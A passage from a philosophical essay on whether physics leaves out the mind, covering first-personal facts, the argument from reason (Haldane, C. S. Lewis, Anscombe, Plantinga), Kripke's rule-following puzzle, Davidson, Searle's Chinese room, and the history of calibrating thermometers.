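
Fine preferred the view that a believer in first-personal facts should give up consistency. On this view, known as fragmentalism, there is one world, but it consists of fragments that are each consistent internally and inconsistent with one another. List's experiences belong to one fragment and his reader's to another. Both sets of facts hold absolutely. But logic and probability theory normally assume that the facts are consistent, so mathematicians would have to rework a good deal to make sense of such a world.

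List leans towards giving up the idea of a single world. Each subject would have their own world, and reality would resemble a library with one book per subject instead of one big book about everything. People could still speak of an objective world, meaning whatever is the same in all the books. But DeBrota and List's objection to relative facts seems to apply here too, because I could not work out from a catalogue of the whole library which book is mine.

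Most philosophers take the remaining option and deny that there are irreducibly first-personal facts. DeBrota and List suggest that these philosophers may struggle to avoid treating consciousness as an illusion. That seems too strong, because someone can hold that List's experience of the screen is real, that it feels a particular way to him, and that it is an impersonal fact that he has it. Each alternative requires people to give up something that has served them well, to make room for a fact that looks a lot like a mark on a map. DeBrota and List think that a parallel problem in quantum mechanics makes this sacrifice more reasonable, but they do not expect experiments alone to settle the matter.

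If there are facts that can be stated only in the first person, they are as much a problem for dualists as for physicalists. In a survey that List cites, 51.9 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as physicalists and 32.1 per cent as non-physicalists. Most people on both sides believe in a single impersonal world and disagree only about what is in it. Chalmers, for example, adds properties of experience to the physical ones. But I could not learn from a complete record of everyone's experiences which of those people is me, and adding immaterial souls to the record would not help. If "I am Christian List" is a fact that physics omits, dualist theories omit it too. A defender of the omission argument therefore cannot use such facts to show that physics in particular leaves out the mind.

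## If thoughts have physical causes, can they still be held for reasons?

Reasoning raises a different problem, because a sum has the same answer from every standpoint. If physics and chemistry determine everything that happens in a brain, the correct answer seems to make no difference to what people think.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane stated this worry in a 1927 essay. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thoughts, he wrote, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, since they might be chemically sound without being logically sound. That included his belief that his brain consisted of atoms, so the view undermined itself. Epicurus had made a similar point about determinism more than two thousand years earlier. He said that people who think everything happens by necessity cannot criticise those who disagree, because by their own account the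 disagreement happens by necessity too.

Haldane later changed his mind. In *Why I am a Materialist* (1940), he recalled that he had long been a materialist in the laboratory. For example, he had predicted that eating ammonium chloride would make his body more acid, and it did when he ate some. Outside the laboratory he had been "a rather vague sort of idealist", partly because he could not see what would guarantee that a chemical process was logical. Reading Engels and Lenin had since persuaded him that minds are processes in brains. But he did not explain what was wrong with his old argument until 1954, when he pointed out in "I Repent an Error" that a computer obeys the laws of physics and can obey the laws of logic at the same time.

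The computer shows that Haldane's conclusion did not follow from his premise. But a computer follows logic only if someone designs it to. By 1954, the argument also had a defender more famous than Haldane.

### The man who feared black dogs

That defender was the literary scholar C. S. Lewis, not to be confused with the philosopher David Lewis. In *Miracles* (1947), he attacked naturalism, by which he meant the view that nothing exists except nature, a single system of events that all happen because of other events in the system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

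1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
4. Belief in naturalism is itself a thought, so if naturalism is true, that belief is not valid either.

He called a thought valid if it gave real insight into how things are. He supported premise 1 with the example of a man who thinks a dog is dangerous. Perhaps the man has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. Or perhaps a black dog bit him when he was a child, and he has feared black dogs ever since. The second explanation discredits his belief, although the fear may be just as powerful a cause as the evidence.

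Lewis applied this argument only to reason. He saw nothing absurd in treating pleasures, pains, fears and mental images as parts of nature. Chalmers takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks physical science can explain much of what people do when they work out a sum, but not how a toothache feels.

### Anscombe's objection

In February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a reply to Lewis at an Oxford debating club. She accused him of confusing irrational causes with non-rational ones, as Smilde (2011) explains in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*. If a man sees snakes because he has delirium tremens, people don't believe the snakes are there, because they know that this illness produces false beliefs. But saying that his neurons fired does not discredit what he thinks, because neurons also fire when people reason well. Premise 1 is plausible for causes like delirium, but naturalists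 do not claim that causes of that kind produce every thought.

Anscombe also argued that "because" can introduce answers to different questions. Suppose a pupil says that 91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13. Her teacher can check this by multiplying. Even a complete explanation from a neurologist of how the pupil's brain produced the words would neither support nor undermine her proof. Naturalists can tell good arguments from bad ones the way everyone else does, by examining the arguments.

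Anscombe was not a naturalist. At the end of her paper, quoted in *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (2021), she said she saw no sufficiently good reason to accept naturalism. But she told Lewis that someone who did accept it "cannot be refuted as you try to refute him".

She was right about the 1947 argument, but grounds and causes are not entirely separate. A juror might hear overwhelming evidence that a man is guilty, but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. The evidence is a good ground for her belief, but it is not why she holds it. She seems to differ from a juror who goes by the evidence in what causes her belief. In 1963, Donald Davidson made a similar argument about actions. People can have one reason for doing something but do it for another, and he thought that the reason they act on must be a cause of what they do.

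### Seeing that something is a reason

Lewis had meanwhile arrived at much the same problem. For the 1960 edition of *Miracles*, he replaced the last ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones and renamed the chapter *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*. He now distinguished two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground for thinking he is ill, since staying in bed did not make him ill. Each step in a train of thought needs a cause in order to happen, and a ground if the train of thought is to be worth anything. Lewis asked what the grounds for a belief have to do with somebody coming to hold it.

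A thought can be a ground for a belief without causing anyone to hold it. Someone who thinks "this is glass" does not draw every conclusion that follows. Lewis therefore proposed that one thought can cause another by "being seen to be, a ground for it". He thought naturalists could not account for this kind of seeing, because the thing known must determine the act of knowing it. He compared this to hearing, where I am not hearing a bell if a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears.

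The comparison supports his argument less than he thought. When I do hear a bell, a physicist can trace the vibrations from the bell to my ear, so the bell appears in the explanation. A complete physical explanation of what I know could likewise include the thing I know about, if that thing has effects. But the fact that 7 times 13 is 91 has no physical effects.

Seeing that something is a ground also cannot always be an extra belief. In 1895 Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise who accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still declines to draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add a fourth premise, and so on for ever. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without adding another premise. This leaves open what kind of process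 the move is, and it could be a physical one.

Smilde thinks the revision improved the argument because Lewis spent less time warning that reason might not work and more time asking why it does. Anscombe agreed in 1981 that the new chapter was better, but she noted that Lewis had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known. She also thought nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with its occurrence.

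### Why the domino stays up

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter offered a partial answer in his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*. He imagined a large network of spring-loaded dominoes that stand up again shortly after they fall. With enough of them, one could build a machine that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in a reserved stretch of the network and tips over the first domino. If the network finds a divisor, a particular row of dominoes falls.

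The network might work by trying one divisor after another. It would not have to try any number above 25, because 26 times 26 is 676, so if 641 were the product of two smaller numbers, at least one of them would be 25 or less. It could also skip numbers such as 4 and 6, since anything they divide is also divisible by 2. The remainders are as follows:

| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
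|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder when it divides 641 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

None of the remainders is 0, so 641 is prime and the row that signals a divisor stays standing. An onlooker who knows nothing about the design points to a domino in that row and asks why it never falls. One can answer either that its neighbour never fell or that 641 is prime.

Both answers are true. If the neighbour had fallen, it would have knocked the domino over. But the neighbour stayed up because *its* neighbour did, and someone who followed the chain back domino by domino might never learn why the whole row was still standing. The second answer explains that, as well as why the row would stay up if the dominoes were heavier or the springs slower, and why a computer without dominoes would reach the same result. Yet the number does not push any domino, and a physicist could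 have predicted everything each domino does from its neighbours.

The second answer does not always apply. If someone has glued the row to the table, the dominoes will still be standing at the end, but not because 641 is prime. The onlooker could check for this by running the network with 637 dominoes instead. Since 637 is 7 times 91, the row should fall, and if it stays up, something is wrong. The glued network is like the juror who dislikes the defendant's face and would have reached the same verdict whatever the evidence, or the man in Lewis's example who would fear any black dog, however gentle.

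This shows that a physical process can depend on whether there are grounds for its result, even though each step has an ordinary physical cause. So Lewis was wrong if he thought that a complete causal explanation leaves no role for grounds. The example does not show that the dominoes reason. Nothing in the network grasps that 641 is prime or would notice anything odd if the row were glued down.

A follower of Lewis can also reply that the arithmetic is there only because a designer, Hofstadter, chose the layout and decided that a row of dominoes would stand for a number. The point about layout is easier to answer, because if the same network had come about by accident, the same row would have stayed up for the same reasons. The point about what the dominoes stand for is harder, because nobody would say that an accidental heap of dominoes was about numbers. Naturalists therefore need to explain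 how a brain can think about something without a designer to say what its states mean, and how brains came to be arranged so that they usually get things right.

### What a faulty computer falls short of

In 1977, Karl Popper agreed that computers refute Haldane's argument as Haldane had stated it, but he added that people use a great deal of logic to design and build them. He then revised the argument in a dialogue between a physicalist and an "interactionist", who believes that mind and body affect each other.

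The interactionist asks what standard a computer fails to meet when it makes a logical mistake. The physicalist suggests other computers, then logic textbooks, then the habits of inference in logicians' brains. But textbooks can contain misprints, and logicians can be wrong. The interactionist then asks whether logicians accept a principle because it is valid, or whether it is valid because they accept it. On the first answer, there is a standard that is not a physical object, and on the second, logicians could not all be mistaken.

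The physicalist then tries to define valid inferences as useful ones. The interactionist replies that a valid inference can lead from a true and useful theory to "1 = 1", which is true but useless. Popper concluded that materialism might be true but nobody could support it by rational argument, because materialists must regard the standards of argument as an illusion.

His best example came from the history of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that he had found a contradiction in the system on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic. The contradiction had gone unnoticed since Frege published the first volume nine years earlier. When Frege read the letter, he wrote that arithmetic was tottering. It is natural to say that he wrote this because his system was inconsistent, and the inconsistency was not an event in anyone's brain.

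Popper seems to have shown that validity is not just a habit in somebody's brain. But it is not a feature of an immaterial soul either, since souls could presumably make mistakes too. A physicalist about minds can accept that there are truths of logic and mathematics and say that brains are good or bad at keeping to them, as the dominoes are. Such truths would be a problem for a physicalist who thinks that everything is physical, including numbers, but they give no special reason to think that the mind isn't physical.

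### Trying to step outside reason

In *The Last Word* (1997), Nagel considered the question from the standpoint of someone who is reasoning. Suppose I tell myself that I accept a simple inference only because evolution gave my ancestors brains that make it. To decide whether this is true, I have to weigh evidence and draw conclusions, so I am relying on inference again. Nagel concluded that nobody can assess reasoning as a whole from outside, because people have to accept some arguments as valid before they can accept a theory about why they accept them.

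Nagel developed the point in *Mind and Cosmos* by contrasting reason with the senses. I can regard my eyesight as a product of natural selection and find that this gives me some reason to trust it, since animals that saw poorly would have been less likely to survive. Here I use reason to check my eyes, but I cannot check reason in the same way. Suppose a driver thinks she is heading north, and then sees the early morning sun on her left. She realises that she has made a mistake. She does not first have to show that a dislike of contradictions helped her ancestors to survive, and she would have to avoid contradicting herself in order to show it.

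John Gray claims in *Straw Dogs* that Darwin has shown that the human mind serves evolutionary success and not truth. As Raymond Tallis notes in The New Atlantis, such sweeping claims undermine themselves. If Gray were right, nobody would have grounds to think that Darwin's theory was true.

Nagel's point about circularity seems correct, but it applies to everyone. C. S. Lewis concluded, through a long chain of inferences, that human reason comes from God's. If he had to know that his reason was trustworthy before relying on it, he could not have learned this from his theology. If he didn't have to, neither do naturalists. They can begin by trusting reason, as everyone must, and then ask how creatures like us came to have it. Their position would be weakened, though, if naturalism turned out to imply that people probably reason badly.

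### Plantinga's probability

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued since the early 1990s that naturalists are in just this position. Let N be naturalism, E the claim that human minds came about by evolution, and R the claim that human faculties are reliable, so that most of the beliefs they produce are true. P(R | N and E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true. Plantinga argues as follows:

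1. P(R | N and E) is low, or at least nobody can tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and realises this has a reason to stop believing R.
3. Anyone who has a reason to stop believing R has a reason to doubt every belief their faculties produce.
4. Those beliefs include N and E, so nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both.

Plantinga does not object to evolution itself, and he thinks God could have guided it to produce reliable minds. He supports premise 1 by arguing that natural selection acts on behaviour, not belief. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who sees a tiger and wants to stroke it. Paul also believes that the best way to stroke a tiger is to run away from it, so he survives.

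Plantinga also doubts whether, on a naturalist view, what people believe affects what they do. If Paul's belief is a state of his brain, its electrical properties make his legs move, and it is hard to see how the state's being *about* a tiger makes any difference.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the chance of reliable faculties is 0.8 if the content of beliefs affects behaviour, and only 0.1 if it does not. A critic of naturalism who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that content has effects will calculate

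P(R | N and E) = (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31.

A naturalist who puts that chance at 0.9 will get (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.73. Neither figure is evidence of anything, but the two people could reach such different figures by disagreeing only about that chance.

The dominoes give some support to the naturalist. The row stays up because of the physical properties of its neighbours, but many of those neighbours would have behaved differently if the starting number had been different, which suggests that the arithmetic is relevant too. Similarly, Paul's brain state has its electrical properties partly because there is a tiger in front of him. Many naturalists think that a brain state is about tigers because of causal connections like this and the behaviour the state leads to. If they are right, Paul's belief could not have been different while everything else stayed the same.

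### Can false beliefs keep anyone alive?

Most naturalists reply that true beliefs help creatures survive. Quine remarked that creatures whose expectations are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Paul's mistake saves him from one tiger, but if he thinks that running away from things is the way to reach them, he will also run away from food. He could have a separate false belief for every situation, each paired with a strange desire that led him to act correctly, but this would take far more luck than having a brain that kept rough track of where things were.

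This reply has limits. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle will be wrong about foxes most of the time, but will probably outlive a rabbit that waits to be sure. Plantinga also imagines people who believe that everything is a witch. They think "that witch has ripe fruit on it" and pick the fruit. Nearly all their beliefs contain the same mistake, but it never harms them. This is a better example than Paul, because naturalism is also a view about what everything ultimately is, and natural selection is unlikely to have eliminated people who got that wrong.

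In 1998, Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober criticised Plantinga's use of probability. They pointed out that natural selection can only act on variants that occur. Imagining a creature with useful false beliefs does not show that any such creature ever competed with our ancestors. They also objected to assessing all human faculties together, since people might be good at judging distances and bad at judging odds. Someone who doubts that nine tenths of human beliefs are true need not doubt that half of them are.

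They also argued that a belief can be improbable given one piece of information but well supported by everything a person knows. A given lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, but a woman who has checked the numbers can be confident that hers won. Plantinga can answer that she has to trust her eyes when she checks, whereas his argument casts doubt on all our faculties at once. He compares the naturalist to someone who has taken a drug that makes most people's thinking unreliable. That person can't establish that their own thinking is reliable by taking a test and judging that it went well.

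That is a fair answer, but the comparison works only if premise 1 is true. We distrust the drug because we know how it affects people. Nobody has comparable evidence that evolution without God's guidance usually produces unreliable minds, and there is a good deal of evidence that animals with brains keep track of food, predators and one another. In subjects where natural selection had given them little help, people then learned to correct themselves by writing down proofs, repeating measurements and letting rivals look for mistakes. As C. S. Lewis observed, people learned about light through experiment and inference, not by growing better eyes. If ordinary faculties are good enough to start that process, P(R | N and E) need not be low. The witch example still gives naturalists a reason to be less confident about their most general theories than about everyday matters such as where to find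 food.

### A reason that moves a hand

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, it would show only that nobody can explain reasoning in purely physical terms. That would support step 3 of the omission argument, at least for reasoning, but it would not establish step 5, the claim that no instrument can register reasoning. Sailors used compasses for centuries before anyone could explain magnetism, and physicists with no word for a proof might still be able to build a machine that reacted to one.

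C. S. Lewis's own view makes step 5 look false. He held that reason constantly changes the physical world, and cited his readers' washed hands and cut fingernails as evidence. If a person's insight moves a hand in a way that physical causes alone would not, then matter somewhere in the brain must depart from what physicists would predict. In a 2013 blog post called *Mind and Cosmos*, after Nagel's book, the physicist Sean Carroll asks anyone who believes in such departures to say exactly how the electrons in our atoms fail to obey their equations. He regards this demand as a reason to doubt that they ever do. But if they did, a sensitive enough instrument should be able to detect the departure.

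A defender of step 5 could avoid this by saying that reasons have no effect on anything an instrument can measure. But then Frege's discovery that his system was inconsistent had no effect on what he wrote, and the pupil would have said that 91 is 7 times 13 whether or not she had worked it out. Haldane, Lewis and Popper all wanted to show that people can believe and say things because they have good reasons, and a defender who took this position would give that up.

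## Can reasoning be detected from outside?

A maths teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can reason does not need a brain scanner, because she can read the pupil's work. Suppose the pupil hands in this proof:

1. If 91 is 7 times 13, then 7 divides 91.
2. If 7 divides 91, then 91 is not prime.
3. 91 is 7 times 13.
4. So 7 divides 91.
5. So 91 is not prime.

A computer program can check the last two lines without any information about the pupil, or even about numbers. It needs only the rule that anyone who has written "If A, then B" and "A" may write "B". Line 3 repeats the words between "if" and "then" in line 1, so the program accepts the words after "then" as line 4. The first three lines need proofs of their own, but a program can check those in much the same way.

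So a physical device can detect that an argument is valid. The shapes of the marks are enough to show this, even if the computer registers only those shapes, as a defender of step 5 of the omission argument (that no instrument can register reasoning) might object. What was going on in the author's brain doesn't affect the argument's validity either, as Anscombe argued against C. S. Lewis. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, the neurologist John Krakauer makes much the same point about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

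A better reply for the defender is that the pupil may have copied the proof from a friend, and the program would still accept it. Detecting that an argument is valid is different from detecting that its author followed the rules of arithmetic, and even an author who followed them might not understand them.

### Plus and quus

If someone gets a hundred sums right, most people will conclude that she is following the rule for addition. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published a problem with this inference, which he had found in Wittgenstein's later work. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as plus if both numbers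 are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past sums fit both functions, so if you want to use the word as you did before, perhaps you should say 5. The sceptic lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, and asks which of them made it true that you meant plus.

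You might answer that you learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the things in the combined heap. But the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5.

A more promising answer is that you would have said 125 if asked yesterday. This is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that would break if dropped, and it presumably depends on the state of your brain. Kripke raised three difficulties for this answer. First, some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Second, people make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function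 for which 28 is correct. Third, the sceptic asked what you *should* say, and a disposition determines only what you *would* say.

Simon Blackburn replied to the first difficulty that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there. Similarly, a person might be disposed to give the right answer for numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could stay the same on Alpha Centauri, but the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody would conclude from this that she is capable of being world champion as she is.

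To deal with mistakes, Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that what someone means by "plus" depends on how she answers when she is sober, rested and clear-headed, provided that her proportion of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she might still mean something like quus and be getting it wrong every time. Warren would presumably deny that this is possible, since on his theory meaning plus is the same thing as having the right disposition. That reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who shares the sceptic's doubt.

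Henry Jackman thinks Kripke's objections work only if each meaning depends on a single disposition, and that we should consider all of a person's dispositions together. This helps with the woman who forgets to carry. If she lays out two rows of 19 marbles, counts 38 and crosses out her 28, she probably meant addition all along. Someone who meant addition without carrying would see nothing to correct. A teacher can observe this difference, but Jackman's approach does not help with numbers too large for anyone to reach.

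Philosophers such as Anandi Hattiangadi deny that meaning obliges anyone to do anything. If you mean plus, 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect, but you might have a good reason to answer 5, such as setting a trick question. This view makes the dispositionalist's task easier, but dispositions still have to determine which answers are correct, including for enormous numbers.

### Looking inward for the rule

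Kripke also argued against a reply open to a defender of step 7, that introspection settles what you mean even if physical dispositions do not. If you had a special feeling whenever you added, such as a slight headache, you could not tell from it whether to say 125 or 5. A mental picture of two heaps coming together would not help either, because it fits quus as well. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian finds it indisputable that a person's actual use of a symbol and the qualities of her experience cannot, even together, make it mean what it does. He regards Kripke's rejection of dispositions as much more controversial.

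This is awkward for step 7, which says that only the subject can detect reasoning. The sceptic had already given you access to everything in your mind, and you could not find the fact she asked for. If an outside observer can't find it either, neither of you has an advantage.

The defender can answer that people know what they mean without having to work it out. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* builds on this point, arguing that speakers cannot know in the same way what they would say in situations that never arise, so what they mean can hardly be the same thing as what they would say. This is a real difficulty for dispositionalists, but it doesn't follow that only the speaker can know what she means. The woman who forgets to carry knows straight away that "+" means addition to her, and her teacher knows it too. The teacher is also a better judge than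 she is of whether she has added correctly.

Kripke's own solution relies on other people. On his reading of Wittgenstein, people may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not too bizarre. Such judgments are useful, for example when choosing a grocer to sell you five apples. Critics reply that people must themselves follow a rule to judge whether her answers agree with theirs, so the sceptic can ask which rule they are following.

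Other philosophers conclude that meaning is something basic. Hattiangadi argued in 2024 that the physical facts do not fix what people's thoughts are about. If she is right, physicalism is false, and step 3 of the omission argument has some support in the case of reasoning as well as experience. Her argument does not support step 7, however. Claudine Verheggen, who also thinks that meaning cannot be explained in more basic terms, argues that a person can have thoughts only by communicating with someone else about a world they share. On that view, a person whom nobody else had ever been in a position to understand would have no reasoning to detect in herself.

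### Davidson's physical thoughts

Donald Davidson, who had argued that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do, thought that mental events must be physical even though there are no strict laws about them. Suppose the pupil sees that 91 is 7 times 13, and this makes her put up her hand. His argument then goes like this:

1. Her insight is a mental event that caused a physical one.
2. Whenever one event causes another, some law without exceptions covers them both.
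3. No law without exceptions mentions mental events as such.
4. So the law that covers her insight and her movement must describe both in physical terms.
5. So her insight has a physical description, and is a physical event.

Davidson called this view anomalous monism. He used an example to show how the same event can fit a law under one description but not another. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, but a law may still connect winds with collapsing buildings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, most earlier identity theorists thought they needed evidence of laws linking types of mental state with types of brain state. Davidson's argument depends on there being no such laws.

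Davidson supported premise 3 by considering how people work out what others think. A man who takes an umbrella to work may expect rain, or he may be returning it to a colleague. To decide, we look for an interpretation that makes his beliefs, wishes and actions reasonable as a whole. Physicists don't apply this standard to electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's remarks about this as "loose ruminations", and Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that no consistent account of this ideal of rationality can do what Davidson's argument requires. Premise 2 is also a strong assumption, since people know of many causes without knowing any law that has no exceptions.

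If Davidson is right, an instrument that registers the event in the pupil's brain has registered her insight. No strict law would let anyone read her thoughts from the instrument, but few instruments need the reliability of a strict law. A smoke alarm, for example, is useful even though burnt toast sets it off. Her teacher could find out what she was thinking by interpreting what she says and does.

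### The man in the Chinese room

Following a rule may not amount to understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, though the story never mentions it. Schank's program could answer questions like this because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said such a program literally understood the story.

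Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in more, along with English rules for choosing which symbols to send back by their shapes alone. Although he doesn't know it, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer would do to answer the questions, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

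Many critics gave what Searle called the systems reply. They argued that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". Searle concluded that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does, including the system.

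That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do something that the person can't. For example, someone who has never heard of measles may have an immune system that recognises the virus. But this is no reason to think that the memorised rules do understand Chinese. Searle complained that his critics assumed they did because the answers were good, when the dispute was about whether good answers show understanding.

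The example also gives little support to the claim that only the subject can detect understanding. If someone told the man by a note in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would send out a sensible reply and stay in his chair. Anyone watching could tell that he hadn't understood. Searle himself was arguing against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. He thought that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, which a physiologist could presumably study.

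In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2026) recalls getting Searle's paper backwards when he first read it as a student. He concluded that our brains are the room, because neurons follow electrochemical rules as blindly as the man follows his rule book. If the room doesn't understand Chinese, he reasoned, nobody understands anything. Love now thinks that words like "understanding" belong to a subjective language that nobody can translate into the language of mechanisms. He cites Davidson in support, but Davidson thought physics could not capture how people make sense of one another, which they do from outside.

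### Does deliberation have to feel like something?

Love relies partly on an argument by Quilty-Dunn and Krakauer in *The Deliberation Taboo* (2026). They complain that cognitive scientists mostly study things people can do automatically, such as detecting a stimulus or parsing a sentence, and neglect conscious, attentive thinking. Some researchers reduce deliberation to automatic processes, and others merely rename it, for instance as "executive function". As Love reports the argument, any pattern of inference specified precisely enough to count as a mechanism could in principle become automatic. Deliberation is by definition not automatic, so whatever makes it special seems to lie outside any such specification.

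But something that could become automatic may not be automatic yet. A learner and an experienced driver may turn the wheel and press the pedals in the same order at a roundabout, but the learner has to stop talking to do it. A list of their movements leaves out this difference, though a passenger notices it at once. Similarly, a description of which conclusions someone draws may leave out how she draws them, but a description of a mechanism might still include this. According to *Symposium on Shea and Frith*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the psychologist Chris Frith have suggested a possible mechanism, in which deliberate reasoning is a series of automatic steps under conscious control. Quilty-Dunn and Krakauer would reasonably ask what the control consists of.

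Another approach defines deliberation by its functions. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four: controlling responses, generating them, justifying them, and regulation. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p. If someone holds back that answer, works out that the ball costs 5p, and explains why, a listener can tell that they have performed the first three functions.

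Quilty-Dunn and Krakauer suggest that consciousness may drive thinking instead of passively monitoring it. In *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, they also argue that model-based planning, which uses a model of the world to predict the results of different actions, is probably never unconscious. If they are right about both, consciousness affects how people think and plan, and therefore probably what they do. That would make deliberation easier to detect from outside.

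Love is more pessimistic. He argues that the same algorithm could run with or without deliberation, and that the only difference is how the person experiences it. He also describes understanding as a "felt grasp" that requires a subject. If he is right, nobody could detect deliberation or understanding in another person by observation alone, and step 7 would hold for an important part of rationality.

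But the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. People often feel they have followed a proof and then discover they can't reproduce it. And most English speakers understand the word "hamburger" without noticing any feeling of understanding. A pupil who says she understands long division and then gets every sum wrong will usually take it back, which would be odd if she had only been reporting a feeling.

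People may not have direct access to their own reasoning. In an interview with Scientific American, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that people are conscious only of things with a sensory aspect, such as mental images and the words they hear in their heads, and know their thoughts only by interpreting these. If he is right, someone who silently works out that 91 is not prime has evidence of her reasoning that nobody else has, because she can hear her inner voice, but she still has to interpret it, much as her teacher interprets her written proof.

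Love could reply that real understanding requires both the ability and the feeling. He says that understanding is not *merely* a matter of having a representation or making an inference. On that view, a teacher can still test the ability with new problems, and only the feeling can't be detected from outside. If two pupils solve the same problems, give the same explanations and correct the same mistakes, but only one has the feeling, it is hard to see why anyone should call the other less rational.

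## What physical instruments can tell about consciousness

A patient who is awake but cannot move or speak depends heavily on others being able to tell that she is conscious. According to steps 4 and 5 of the omission argument, no instrument could detect her consciousness, because instruments register only what physical theories describe, and those theories do not describe consciousness. Researchers have built instruments to look for it anyway. Their methods are easier to judge after seeing how people came to trust the thermometer, which they also had to build before they knew what it measured.

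### Thermometers that disagreed

Suppose someone fills three glass tubes, one with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between the marks into a hundred equal degrees. When the mercury reaches 50, the alcohol will be at 44 and the water at 26. To find out which is right, one would have to compare them with the true temperature, which can only be found with a thermometer. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, describes how investigators dealt with it.

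In 1772 the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculated how warm each mixture should be. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. John Dalton later objected that De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

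In the 1840s the French chemist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if thermometers of a certain type measure temperature, they should at least agree with one another. He had to assume little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass showed 354. But two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 of a degree. Regnault still used mercury thermometers to make small corrections to his air thermometers, because mercury was accurate enough for that.

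The earliest instruments relied on something even cruder, the bodily feeling of hot and cold. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, so people began using it to correct the sensations that had first given them a reason to trust it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, this circularity seems vicious only if you insist on a starting point that presupposes nothing.

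Like Becquerel's photographic plate, the thermometer counts against step 4. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace defended the air thermometer with a theory about caloric, a fluid of heat that does not exist, but the thermometer still registered temperature. An instrument might likewise respond to experiences that no physical theory describes as such.

### Calibrating against people who may be wrong

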